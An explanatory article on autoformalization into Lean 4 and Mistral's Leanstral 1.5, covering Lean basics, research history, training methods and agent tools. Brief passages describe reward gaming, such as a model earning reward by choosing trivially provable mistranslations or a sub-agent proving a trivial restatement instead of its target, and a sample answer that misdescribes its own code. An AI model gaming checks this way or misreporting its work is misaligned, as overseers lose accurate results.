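# Autoformalization in Mistral's Leanstral 1.5

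## Lean 4, formal statements and the task of autoformalization

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. Researchers also use the word for translating a description of what a program should do into a precise claim about its code. Leanstral 1.5, a language model that the French company Mistral AI released in the summer of 2026, works in the formal language Lean 4. Mistral describes the model as optimised for both theorem proving and autoformalization, which require different abilities.

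Lean 4 is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a model writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and Lean checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's manual. Much of the early research on autoformalization used two other proof assistants, Mizar and Isabelle, which have their own languages.

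Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type. In programming, a type specifies what kind of thing a value is, as the number 3 has the type "integer". Lean checks a proof by checking that its type matches the theorem. The kernel, a small program at the core of the system, does this, and according to Lean's reference manual it does nothing other than check proof terms. People rarely write those terms by hand. They write tactics, short commands such as "rewrite this expression" or "do the algebra", from which Lean builds the term that the kernel then checks. The kernel will therefore reject an invalid proof even if a tactic has a bug or a language model wrote the tactics.

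Every check starts from definitions, and most of these come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) reported that in August 2026 the library had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated by software, along with 770 contributors and 28 maintainers who decide what is added. New proofs can cite any of its theorems and new statements can use any of its definitions, so for most users Mathlib determines what words like "continuous" or "odd" mean in Lean. Rothgang noted that reviewers of a paper with certified proofs would still have to review its definitions.

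### One theorem from sentence to proof

Take the sentence "the sum of two odd integers is even". A formal statement of it, meaning the theorem as Lean code with or without a proof, can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads the library. The word `theorem` introduces a claim, and `odd_plus_odd` is a name the writer chose for it. The round brackets contain the claim's variables and assumptions. In `a b : ℤ`, the colon means "of type" and ℤ is the usual symbol for the integers, so the bracket introduces two integers, a and b. `ha : Odd a` is the assumption that a is odd, with `ha` as a label for later use, and `hb` does the same for b. The colon at the end of the line introduces the conclusion, `Even (a + b)`. The symbol `:=` separates the statement from the proof that follows,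 and `by` means that the proof consists of tactics.

In Mathlib, a number a is `Odd` if a = 2k + 1 for some k, and `Even` if a = r + r for some r. These definitions apply to many number systems besides the integers, so the symbol ℤ in the statement is important. If the translator had written ℚ (the rational numbers) instead, k and r could be fractions, so every number would be both odd and even and the theorem would be true but trivial.

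The last word, `sorry`, stands in for the missing proof. The code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it, but with a warning. For a statement that ends in `sorry`, compiling shows only that the names exist and the types fit together. If `Even` were changed to `Odd` in the conclusion, the file would still compile, although the claim would be false. The *Introduction* to Mathematics in Lean "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem this way in a single line. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom, an assumption without proof. According to Lean's manual, the command `#print axioms` then lists `sorryAx` for every theorem that depends on one, even indirectly.

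Here is the same theorem with a finished proof:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m + 1
  rw [hk, hm]
  ring
```

The statement is the same, character for character. The first tactic unpacks the assumption that a is odd, which gives an integer k and the equation a = 2k + 1, labelled `hk`. The second does the same for b, with m in place of k. Proving that a + b is even requires an r with a + b = r + r, and `use` supplies k + m + 1. Then `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a and b with their expressions in k and m. That leaves (2k + 1) + (2m + 1) = (k + m + 1) + (k + m + 1), which `ring`, a tactic for routine algebra, proves.

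Mathlib already contains a more general form of this theorem, `Odd.add_odd`, so the single line `exact Odd.add_odd ha hb` could replace all five tactics. A tutorial by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, works through the similar case of two even integers and shows how the command `exact?` searches the library for such shortcuts. The kernel accepts either proof, and the choice does not change the theorem's statement.

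### What autoformalization translates

In the example, a person translated the English sentence into Lean. In statement autoformalization, a machine takes an informal claim and returns a formal statement, normally with `sorry` in place of the proof. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the output correct if it passes the formal language's syntax check and has the same meaning as the original. A statement that meets the second condition is called faithful. Lean can check only the first condition, because the English sentence is not part of its input.

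A statement can use only concepts that are defined in Lean. When a text relies on something that Mathlib lacks, the translator has to define it first, and any mistake in the definition carries over to every theorem that uses it. School and competition problems rarely raise this difficulty, but *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a translation system built on top of Leanstral 1.5, reports that research mathematics raises it constantly. The paper describes long chains of interdependent definitions and lemmas that are often missing from the libraries. It also cites an expert review of formalization work by Anthropic's model Claude, which found that Claude was strong at repairing proofs locally and poor at definitions.

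Proof autoformalization turns an informal proof into a formal one that makes the same argument. For Jana and colleagues, this means that the formal proof keeps the original's strategy, including its intermediate lemmas, and adds no assumptions. The requirement matters most when the original contains an error. A system that silently repairs a faulty step produces a valid proof of the theorem but misleads anyone who wanted to know whether the published argument holds.

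Theorem proving differs from autoformalization in that the system starts with a formal statement and may prove it in any way it can. The task is convenient for training because success is easy to check: the kernel either accepts a complete proof or does not. In one of the two reinforcement-learning environments that Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes, the model receives a theorem statement and has to prove or disprove it. People can supply the formal statements even in very large projects. Jana and colleagues report that Claude produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, using six billion output tokens over eleven days, but mathematicians had supplied the statements it was to prove.

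### From Mizar to reasoning models

The methods from before 2025 still matter, but the scores belong to models that are now outdated. Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban (2018), in *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics*, were the first to train neural networks for autoformalization. They had almost no paired informal and formal sentences, so they generated about a million pairs from formal Mizar text, using a tool that Grzegorz Bancerek had developed over two decades to turn Mizar into readable LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. Their best network reproduced the original Mizar exactly for 65.73% of some 105,000 test sentences, but this score is inflated because more than half of those sentences also occurred in the training data. An intermediate version that scored 57.68% overall scored 37.64% on the sentences that were new to it. The generated LaTeX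 was also far more regular than anything a mathematician would write. Wang and Kaliszyk (2019), in *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar*, compared three translation models, supervised and unsupervised, and added a mechanism for working out types.

Large language models removed the need for a paired corpus. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used few-shot prompting, which meant showing a model a few worked translations and then a new problem. Many competition problems ask for a number, but a theorem has to state a claim, so the team first appended the answer to each question. Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, translated 38 of 150 problems (25.3%) perfectly into Isabelle. The most common error, with 46 cases, was failing to match an informal idea with its formal counterpart. For example,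 in a problem about a linear function, Codex wrote `linear f`, as though Isabelle had a ready-made term for it. It translated the problem correctly once the prompt included an example about lines.

The flawed translations were still useful as training material. The same team had a theorem prover attempt them and trained it on the proofs it found, and its success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. A prover can learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated problem, but that proof does not solve the original problem.

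Jiang, Li and Jamnik returned to paired text and reverse translation in *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization* (NeurIPS 2024), this time using GPT-4 as the translator. It described 244,000 Isabelle statements and 88,000 Lean statements in English, and the resulting 332,000 pairs form the MMA dataset. Translating from formal language to English is easier than the reverse because a formal statement spells out everything the English version needs, while a mathematician who writes "two roots of the equation" may leave the reader to assume that the roots are distinct. Even so, when the team checked 200 of the pairs by hand, only 74% of the English versions were completely correct. The team then trained two open models on the pairs, including Mistral 7B, an early model from the company behind Leanstral. At best, 29 to 31% of the translations on two benchmarks needed little or no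 correction, compared with none before the training. Models trained on both formal languages also did better than those trained on one.

MMA paired statements only, without proofs. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a smaller dataset that included proofs, because these can expose errors in the statements. A wrong statement can compile on its own, but a proof written for the right statement may then fail and produce a Lean error message that reveals the fault.

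By 2025 the models reasoned before they translated. The StepFun-Formalizer paper argued that earlier systems tended to lack either knowledge of Lean or the ability to work out what a problem means, and illustrated this with a problem about donuts. Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, which are sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to find the least she can pay. A version of Claude 4 understood the problem but called a function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that does not exist in Lean 4. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised translation model, produced a statement in which each donut cost $7.49. StepFun-Formalizer correctly let n stand for the number of dozens and required 12n to be at least 550.

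Its training combined about 183,000 machine-made pairs, which taught knowledge of Lean, with 5,800 worked examples of the reasoning that leads from a problem to its formal statement. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever Lean could prove its output equivalent to a human-written statement. Under the same kind of check, the larger of the two models correctly formalized 40.5% of the FormalMATH-Lite benchmark and 26.7% of ProverBench on the first attempt. Because the check relied on a single automatic search for a proof of equivalence, it may have rejected some correct translations.

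Much of the newer work puts the model inside an agent instead of having it translate in a single attempt. The agent is a program that lets the model run Lean, search the library, read the error messages and try again until the code passes. Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 to work this way, editing files, running commands and using Lean as it goes.

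## Leanstral 1.5: its release, design and training

Mistral AI dates Leanstral 1.5 to 30 June 2026 on its model card and announced it on 2 July. It replaced Leanstral, which the company had released on 16 March as its first open-source code agent for Lean 4. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), the first version's model card, the company retired that version on the day its successor appeared.

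Leanstral 1.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The Apache 2.0 licence allows people to use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. Mistral also ran the model on its own servers and temporarily offered free access through an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). Mistral AI's *Changelog* introduced the model on 30 June with a retirement date of 30 September for this service, and listed the model as deprecated on 29 September.

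Mistral named no replacement for Leanstral 1.5, although its changelog entries of the same day for two other models each point users to a successor. This is odd, because under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* the company announces a deprecation once a replacement is available. In mid-November, Mistral AI's *Models Overview* listed no current Lean model. The only trace of a successor is in Opper's *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1*, which describes a point release that supersedes 1.5. Opper sells access to other companies' models but offers no way to use this one, and Mistral's changelog has no entry for it.

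The retirement applies to the hosted service, since the lifecycle policy covers only models on Mistral's servers. None of the notices withdraws the weights, which Mistral published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People can keep running them on their own hardware, as The Rundown AI's *Leanstral 1.5 at a glance* (2026) pointed out a month before the retirement. The licence's copyright grant is irrevocable, so existing copies stay legal to use and pass on. The weights are also better for repeating an experiment than the API was, because Leanstral 1.5 was a "Labs" model, Mistral's label for experimental releases, and the policy allows Mistral to change Labs models without telling users.

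### A large model that uses a small part of itself

Mistral AI's download page for the weights, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, lists 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one). The announcement rounds the second figure down to 6 billion. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that certain layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Leanstral 1.5 has 128 experts and uses 4 at a time. About 5.5% of all parameters are active for a given token, a larger share than 4 in 128, because other parts of such a network, including the attention layers, process every token.

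This reduces the computation needed for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Mistral's example command for running it splits the model across four processors. Needing less computation per token suits a proof agent, which may write and discard many attempts before one passes. In March, Mistral AI put the cost of one run through its own proof-engineering benchmark at $18 for the first Leanstral and $1,650 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus scored far higher.

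The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 256,000 tokens, though Mistral recommends using no more than 200,000. Long proofs exceed that, so the agent program compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a shorter version. In Mistral's sample configuration, this happens at 168,000 tokens. The model accepts images as well as text, so a user could in principle give it a photographed page of mathematics. It can answer directly or reason at length first, and Mistral recommends reasoning first for complex prompts.

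Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, a page on the company's legal site, lists Mistral Small 4 as the base model of the whole Leanstral family. Mistral describes Small 4 as a hybrid of instruction-following, reasoning and coding, and released it on the same day as the first Leanstral. The download page in turn lists the first Leanstral as the base of version 1.5. According to the changelog, the update brought longer-context reasoning and "improved SFT mixture quality". SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the second of the model's three training stages.

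### From mid-training to reinforcement learning

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 with mid-training, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In mid-training, a language model usually keeps learning to predict the next token of a text, as in its initial training, but on material closer to the tasks it will be used for. For a Lean model, this could include Lean code and mathematical writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response. The "mixture" in the changelog is the blend of these examples. Mistral names the first two stages in its announcement but doesn't describe the data used in either.

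In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed ones less likely. This doesn't require example answers. Mistral used the algorithm CISPO, short for "clipped IS-weight policy optimization", where IS stands for importance sampling. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO in June 2025 in the technical report on its MiniMax-M1 model.

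Training first converts each attempt's score into an advantage, A, which measures how much better the attempt did than others at the same task. MiniMax subtracted the group's average score and divided by the scores' standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a theorem succeed, scoring 1 each, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem, so the training problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

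A complication arises because generating attempts is expensive, and developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. To correct for this, the algorithm computes a ratio for every token:

```
r = probability of the token under the current model
    ÷ probability of the token under the model that wrote it
```

A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 3% has r = 3. Large ratios can make training unstable, so algorithms limit them. PPO, the older standard method, and its descendant GRPO limit the size of the whole update. Once r exceeds a typical limit of 1.2, a token from a successful attempt stops contributing to updates for the rest of that batch. MiniMax found that this removed the wrong tokens, including words such as "However" and "Wait", which a model uses when it goes back to check its reasoning.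 These words are rare at first, so their ratios grow quickly and they were among the first to drop out.

CISPO clips the ratio alone and leaves the token in play. In simple form, each token adds this amount to the quantity that training increases:

```
min(r, c) × A × log(probability of the token under the current model)
```

Here c is the cap, and training treats min(r, c) as a fixed number and adjusts only the last factor. If c were 2, the token with r = 3 would have a weight of 2, whereas PPO would have ignored it. MiniMax's full formula also has a lower limit on r, but the company did not use it in practice. In a comparison on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, a strong rival method, in half as many training steps.

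That comparison used numerical answers, not Lean proofs. Mistral's announcement gives neither its CISPO settings nor its reason for choosing the method. One plausible reason is that proof agents need the behaviour MiniMax wanted to preserve, since an agent often has to abandon its plan after reading an error message. The training environments set the criteria for scoring, and CISPO only determines how strongly a score affects each token.

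### Two environments, one kind of reward

The announcement describes two such environments. In the first, which Mistral calls multiturn, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads the Lean compiler's response and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Take the theorem from the previous section, that the sum of two odd integers a = 2k + 1 and b = 2m + 1 is even. If the model gave half of the sum as k + m instead of k + m + 1, the `ring` tactic would fail and Lean would display the equation it could not prove, which the model could use to correct its next attempt. If the statement had wrongly claimed that the sum is odd, the model could still succeed by disproving it, for example with a = b = 1.

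The second environment gives the model a programmer's tools. The model can edit files, run commands in bash, a command-line program, and query Lean's language server, which provides code editors with the type of each expression and what remains to be proved at a given line. The tasks include finishing partial proofs in a repository (a project's collection of files) and building the auxiliary lemmas they need, and they can last through several compactions. Mistral had already trained the first Leanstral to use lean-lsp-mcp, a common tool that connects AI agents to the language server.

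At the end of such a task, Mistral's version of SafeVerify, a checking program, compares the result with a list of target theorems. According to SafeVerify's documentation, each target must reappear in the submitted file with the same name and statement, so a model cannot pass by proving something easier.

In both environments, the model succeeds by producing an accepted proof about a formal statement it received at the start. The check uses no English text. A model can therefore earn full reward without having to decide what an English sentence means, because the person or program that wrote the formal statement already decided that.

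Letting the model write the statement too would not fix this if the reward still depended only on proof. If the model translated the English sentence about odd integers using ℚ instead of ℤ, it would earn full reward for proving the resulting trivial theorem. Over many tasks, it could learn to prefer statements that are easy to prove. Mistral's environments prevent this by fixing the statements in advance, which also means the model does no translation.

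The training may still help with translation indirectly. A model that has practised disproving statements should be better at noticing when its own formal version of a true claim is false. This would catch the translation in which the sum is odd, but not the one about rational numbers, which is true but has a different meaning from the original. Writing auxiliary lemmas gives the model practice in writing statements that compile and use names that exist in Mathlib. However, a lemma is useful if it helps prove the target, and it need not correspond to any sentence in a source.

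SafeVerify's check of definitions is also incomplete. The submission must keep every finished definition in the target file, but where the target has only a stub ending in `sorry`, the model may fill in any definition of the right type. Whether that definition captures the intended concept then depends on how tightly the target theorems constrain it. This description is based on the tool's public documentation, and Mistral's training version may differ.

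### Where skill at translation could come from

Fine-tuning on pairs of informal and formal text in the earlier stages could teach translation directly, as it did for the systems trained on the MMA pairs. *ProofBridge* (2025) extends the idea to proofs, aiming to learn to translate an informal theorem and its proof into a Lean theorem and proof. Reinforcement learning can also help if the reward compares the output with a reference translation, as it did for StepFun-Formalizer, because an easier statement would normally fail the comparison.

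Mistral may have used either approach. The better fine-tuning mixture mentioned in the changelog could mean more or cleaner translation examples, but it could equally mean better proofs. In March the company promised a technical report on its training approach, where this information would naturally appear.

On the model card, Mistral AI calls Leanstral 1.5 "optimised for automated theorem proving and autoformalization", but the card gives no evidence for either claim. The announcement supports the theorem-proving claim with results on five benchmarks, but it has no score for turning prose into formal statements. The closest benchmark is FLTEval, which is built from real changes to a project that is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. Mistral's March description of FLTEval includes defining new mathematical concepts correctly as well as completing proofs. The announcement also describes a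 search for software bugs in which Leanstral 1.5 wrote the properties that it then tried to prove.

Mistral has published a few examples of translation. In March it gave the first Leanstral the definitions of a small programming language used for teaching, written in the proof assistant Rocq, and asked for a Lean version. The model translated the definitions, including custom notation. It then translated a theorem about a program that adds 2 to a variable, and proved it without having seen the Rocq proof. These results show command of Lean, but the source was already formal, so the model did not have to resolve the ambiguities of ordinary language.

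In a sample answer on the download page for Leanstral 1.5, the model's code contradicts its comment. The prompt asked the model to define transition rules, which specify how a system may move from one state to the next. The model had to write them as an inductive proposition, which is a property defined by listing the rules that make it true. It used a counter as its example. The comment said that the counter could only go up by one, but the code below included a rule that doubles the count. Lean ignores comments, so its checks would not reveal the contradiction.

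The model then offered a simpler version in which the only rule leads from n to n + 1. It added a lemma that this relation holds between 0 and every positive number, and called the proof trivial. The lemma is false because the relation describes a single step, so it connects 0 only to 1. The model had confused taking one step with reaching a number eventually, which requires a separate definition. The model did not have access to Lean in this example. An agent that tried to prove the lemma in Lean would probably have discovered this second mistake, since no proof could pass, but it could have finished its work with the doubling rule still in place. One answer also cannot establish an error rate.

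Like AIPROVER, *Magenta* (2026) uses Leanstral to translate proofs. It gives the model a fixed theorem statement and an informal solution, and asks for a Lean proof that follows the solution. The prompt forbids changing the statement, switching to a different proof strategy, repairing faulty mathematics, or using exhaustive computation that isn't in the solution. A proof could break any of these rules except the first and still earn the reward that Mistral describes.

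## How an agent turns prose into a Lean statement

Mistral's documentation describes the tools that Leanstral 1.5 can use but gives no procedure for translating prose. In Mistral Vibe, the company's command-line agent, the model has the same kinds of tools it had in training. Mistral also recommends adding lean-lsp-mcp, an open-source program that Oliver Dressler wrote in 2025, according to its PyPI page. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

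Glama, a directory of such programs, lists 18 tools in lean-lsp-mcp. Some search Mathlib, some show how Lean interprets a piece of code, and many help with proofs, for example by trying several tactics at once. None compares a Lean statement with an English sentence, but researchers have still used the program for translation. Dressler's page mentions MerLean, which formalizes quantum computing, and M2F, which formalizes mathematical literature.

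### A worked example

For example, an agent could use these tools to translate "every subgroup of a cyclic group is cyclic" into Lean. The steps below are an illustration, not output from Leanstral.

Roughly, a group is a collection with an operation that combines any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −5 as the inverse of 5. A group is cyclic if a single element, together with its inverse, generates all the others. The integers are cyclic because you can reach every integer by repeatedly adding or subtracting 1. A subgroup is a group inside a larger one. For example, the even integers are a subgroup of the integers, and 2 generates them.

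To formalize "every subgroup of a cyclic group is cyclic", the agent starts by identifying what the sentence is about and what it claims. The objects are a group G and a subgroup H of G, the assumption is that G is cyclic, and the conclusion is that H is cyclic. "A cyclic group" here means any cyclic group, although in "we found a cyclic group" it would mean a particular one. If the agent read "every subgroup" as "some subgroup", Lean would still accept the resulting statement, but the statement would be true of all groups, because the subgroup containing only the identity is always cyclic.

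Next, the agent needs Mathlib's names for these concepts, which are `IsCyclic` and `Subgroup`. It can search in ordinary English with `lean_leansearch` or by the form of an expression with `lean_loogle`. It can then confirm that a name exists with `lean_local_search` and read its type and documentation with `lean_hover_info`. Lean reports an error if the agent invents a name, but it usually accepts a real name with the wrong meaning as long as the types fit.

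Mathlib has one set of names for groups that use multiplication and another for groups that use addition, so the integers under addition are `IsAddCyclic`, not `IsCyclic`. An annotation in the library generates the additive version of a theorem. An agent has to add this annotation to its own theorem, or state the additive version separately, for the theorem to apply directly to the integers.

Documentation can also mislead. In the copy of Mathlib's file on cyclic groups that the search site LeanSearch publishes, the opening comment describes a group as cyclic if every element is gⁿ for some natural number n. The code below it allows any integer n, including negative ones. If an agent wrote its own definition from the comment, the inverse of g would have to equal gⁿ for some natural number n, so gⁿ⁺¹ would be the identity and the powers of g would repeat. Only finite groups could then count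 as cyclic. The agent could still prove the theorem about subgroups, but the theorem would no longer cover the integers.

With the names settled, the agent has to make explicit what the sentence leaves unsaid. In Lean, a type G on its own is just a collection of things. Adding `[Group G]` gives it a group operation, and `[IsCyclic G]` adds the assumption that the group is cyclic. Square brackets mark assumptions that Lean looks up by itself whenever someone uses the theorem. The declaration then looks like this:

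```lean
import Mathlib

theorem subgroup_cyclic (G : Type*) [Group G] [IsCyclic G]
    (H : Subgroup G) : IsCyclic H := by
  sorry
```

When the agent compiles the file and calls `lean_diagnostic_messages`, the only message is a warning about `sorry`. Small changes to the statement give very different results:

| Change | Does Lean accept it? | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Omit `[Group G]` | No | None, because `Subgroup G` requires a group |
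| Omit `[IsCyclic G]` | Yes | Every subgroup of every group is cyclic, which is false |
| Add `[Finite G]` | Yes | True, but only about finite groups |
| Conclude `IsCyclic G` | Yes | True, but it only repeats the assumption |
| Replace `Group` with `CommGroup` | Yes | Equivalent to the original |

The last change introduces `CommGroup`, which requires that the order of combining two elements makes no difference. Every cyclic group has this property, so the theorem still covers the same groups. A reviewer who compared the statement with the English word by word might wrongly reject it as too narrow.

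Error messages can lead an agent to the false version in the table. If its first draft omits both `[Group G]` and `[IsCyclic G]`, Lean reports that it cannot find a group structure on G. The agent adds `[Group G]`, and the file compiles. Lean does not flag the missing `[IsCyclic G]`, because a claim about all groups is as well formed as a claim about cyclic ones.

The agent could discover this mistake by trying to prove the statement, which is false. A counterexample is the group of four elements in which each element is its own inverse, because the group is a subgroup of itself and no single element generates it. Trying to prove the version that concludes `IsCyclic G` would not reveal its mistake. The tactic `infer_instance`, which looks up facts Lean already has, proves that version in one step. It also proves the correct statement in one step, because Mathlib contains the theorem.

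Another way to check a draft is to read it back. Glama's list marks `lean_goal` as the most important tool, mainly because it shows what remains to be proved at any point. At the word `sorry`, it shows the whole statement as Lean has understood it:

```
G : Type u_1
inst✝¹ : Group G
inst✝ : IsCyclic G
H : Subgroup G
⊢ IsCyclic ↥H
```

The daggers mark assumptions without a name, and the symbol ⊢ precedes the conclusion. Lean added the arrow before H, which turns the subgroup into a type so that `IsCyclic` can apply to it. The agent can now compare each line with the sentence, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the agent understands the English.

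For a textbook fact like this one, the agent can also look for an existing formal version. LeanSearch pairs the Mathlib entry `Subgroup.isCyclic` with the same sentence as the example, and `exact Subgroup.isCyclic H` proves the draft. This shows that the draft is no stronger than the library's theorem. It may be weaker, since the same line would also prove a version restricted to finite groups. A theorem from a new paper usually has no such entry.

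### Review in longer projects

An early mistake in a long formalization can lead to a lot of rework. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had a team of AI agents formalize a theorem about matrix-product states, which describe quantum systems arranged in a chain. The agents assumed two normalization conditions at once, although a typical state can satisfy only one of them. The theorem they proved was correct but applied to a much smaller class of states. By the time the human supervisors noticed, many later lemmas relied on the extra assumption, and the agents had to reorganize much of the earlier work.

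The supervisors found such problems by reading a blueprint, a plain-language outline that links each result to its Lean code. They reviewed it six times. Repeated edits had made some of the blueprint's wording inconsistent with correct Lean statements, so the team added steps to keep the two aligned.

*Lea* (Patel, Arturi et al., 2026) describes a tool for mathematicians that makes human review an explicit stage. Software can mark a result as "formalized" or "verified", but only a person can mark it as "audited", and that mark disappears if the statement or any project file it depends on changes. In a test, a mathematician sent 28 messages to guide the system through a proof about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Most of the messages approved a definition or an approach that the agent had proposed. The work needed one substantive correction, because a sub-agent had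 proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.

### The reachability example on the model card

In the sample answer on the Leanstral 1.5 download page, the model translates its own words into Lean. It describes its lemma as an attempt to prove that "any positive natural number is reachable from the initial state 0", and writes the conclusion as `ValidTransition 0 n` for every n greater than 0.

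`ValidTransition` has three rules. A counter at s can move to s + 1, a counter at s can move to 2s, and a counter at 0 can stay at 0. The last rule is redundant, because doubling 0 also gives 0. `ValidTransition 0 n` holds only if applying one rule once leads from 0 to n. From 0, the rules lead only to 1 or back to 0, so the lemma fails at n = 2. The counter can reach 2, but it takes two transitions, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

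The lemma for `CounterTrans`, the simpler relation with only the rule from n to n + 1, fails at n = 2 for the same reason. The induction described as trivial in the model's output would have to derive `CounterTrans 0 (n + 1)` from `CounterTrans 0 n`. That requires joining two moves into one, and the relation has no rule for doing so.

Neither lemma would compile as printed, because the first proof breaks off after the comment "Wait, this is messy..." and the second lemma has no proof. Both would compile with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

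The repair uses the reflexive-transitive closure of the relation. This is a new relation that holds between two states if zero or more steps lead from one to the other. Mathlib's name for it is `Relation.ReflTransGen`:

```lean
inductive CounterTrans : ℕ → ℕ → Prop
  | valid : ∀ n, CounterTrans n (n + 1)

theorem reach (n : ℕ) : Relation.ReflTransGen CounterTrans 0 n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact Relation.ReflTransGen.refl
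  | succ n ih => exact ih.tail (CounterTrans.valid n)
```

With this change, the proof is a short induction. In the `zero` case, `refl` supplies the required path from 0 to 0, which has no steps. In the `succ` case, the assumption `ih` provides a path from 0 to n, and `tail` adds a step from n to n + 1.

The repaired theorem also holds for `ValidTransition`, which includes the rule from s to s + 1, so proving it would not expose the conflict between the doubling rule and the model's comment. Trying to prove the claim in the comment, that every transition raises the count by exactly one, would expose the conflict because `ValidTransition` allows a move from 2 to 4.

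The sample is limited evidence about Leanstral 1.5. The prompt named no system and gave no rules, so the model had to invent both. Mistral AI's page shows only one call to Lean, in a separate example where the model uses `lean_run_code` on different code, and the page does not include the result.

The answer may not come from version 1.5. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 119B A6B*, the card for the March release, has the same text word for word. Mistral recommends a temperature of 1.0 for both versions and uses it in the sample code. At that setting the model samples words partly at random, so two models would be very unlikely to produce identical answers of this length. Mistral most likely copied the example from the old card to the new one.

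### From Rocq to Lean

In March, Mistral asked the first Leanstral to translate Rocq definitions from *Imp* (2010), a textbook chapter written when Rocq was still called Coq. Imp is a small imperative language, meaning its programs are commands that change the values of variables. It has assignments, sequences of commands, if-then-else statements and while loops.

Mistral AI's published Lean code centres on `ceval`, a relation between a command, the state before it runs and the state after it finishes. A state records the value of every variable. Seven rules define the relation. Under the assignment rule, if an expression has the value n in state `st`, assigning it to a variable leads from `st` to the same state with that variable set to n. Under the sequence rule, if one command leads from `st` to `st'` and another leads from `st'` to `st''`, running both in order leads from `st` to `st''`.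 `CounterTrans` has no such sequence rule, so it can only describe single steps.

The program `plus2` sets X to X + 2, and the theorem `plus2_spec` states that it does so. The theorem's assumptions are `st "X" = n`, meaning that X starts with the value n, and `plus2 / st ⇒ st'`, meaning that running the program in state `st` ends in state `st'`. The conclusion is `st' "X" = n + 2`.

The theorem's meaning depends on the definition of `ceval`. It assumes that a run from `st` to `st'` exists but does not prove this. If the model had left out the rule for assignment, `plus2` would have no runs. The theorem would then be true because its second assumption could never hold, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Mistral reported that the conversion succeeded but described no separate check that the Lean rules match the Rocq ones.

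Such a check is possible when the source is formal. The Rocq text fixes the type of every variable, lists every assumption and links every name to a definition, so the correctness of a translation can itself be stated and proved as a theorem. The software-verification company Theorem used this approach in its *lf-lean* project on all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, the textbook that includes the Imp chapter.

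For each Rocq statement, the company's software generated a theorem that any correct translation had to satisfy. An AI agent wrote the Lean version, another program imported it back into Rocq, and the agent then had to prove in Rocq that the imported copy was equivalent to the original. A grader checked that the proof was valid, proved the required theorem, and used no unsupported assumptions. The agents translated and verified 1,237 statements (97%) without help. The other 39 depended on six very difficult ones, which people solved in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The equivalence proofs were about 215,000 lines long, for about 6,000 lines of Rocq statements.

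Two data types are usually considered equivalent if there is a conversion in each direction and each conversion undoes the other. This definition is too weak for propositions, because any two true propositions imply each other. It would count "the sum of two odd integers is even" and "every subgroup of a cyclic group is cyclic" as translations of one another. *lf-lean* therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, acknowledged that this strict test pushes the model towards copying the structure of the Rocq code, which makes the Lean less natural.

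A proof translated out of Lean also has to keep its original statement. *Lean2Isabelle*, a system for translating Lean proofs into Isabelle, first predicts the Isabelle statement and then writes the proof. Its developers test the proof-writing step with both the predicted statement and a verified one, which separates errors in translating the statement from failures to prove it.

None of these methods works directly on prose. An English sentence is not an expression in Rocq or Lean, so nobody can state a theorem that a formal statement is equivalent to it. Someone must first decide what the sentence means. Translating between formal languages does not require this decision because whoever wrote the source already made it, and even a perfect translation preserves any mistake they made.

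## What it means for a formal statement to be faithful

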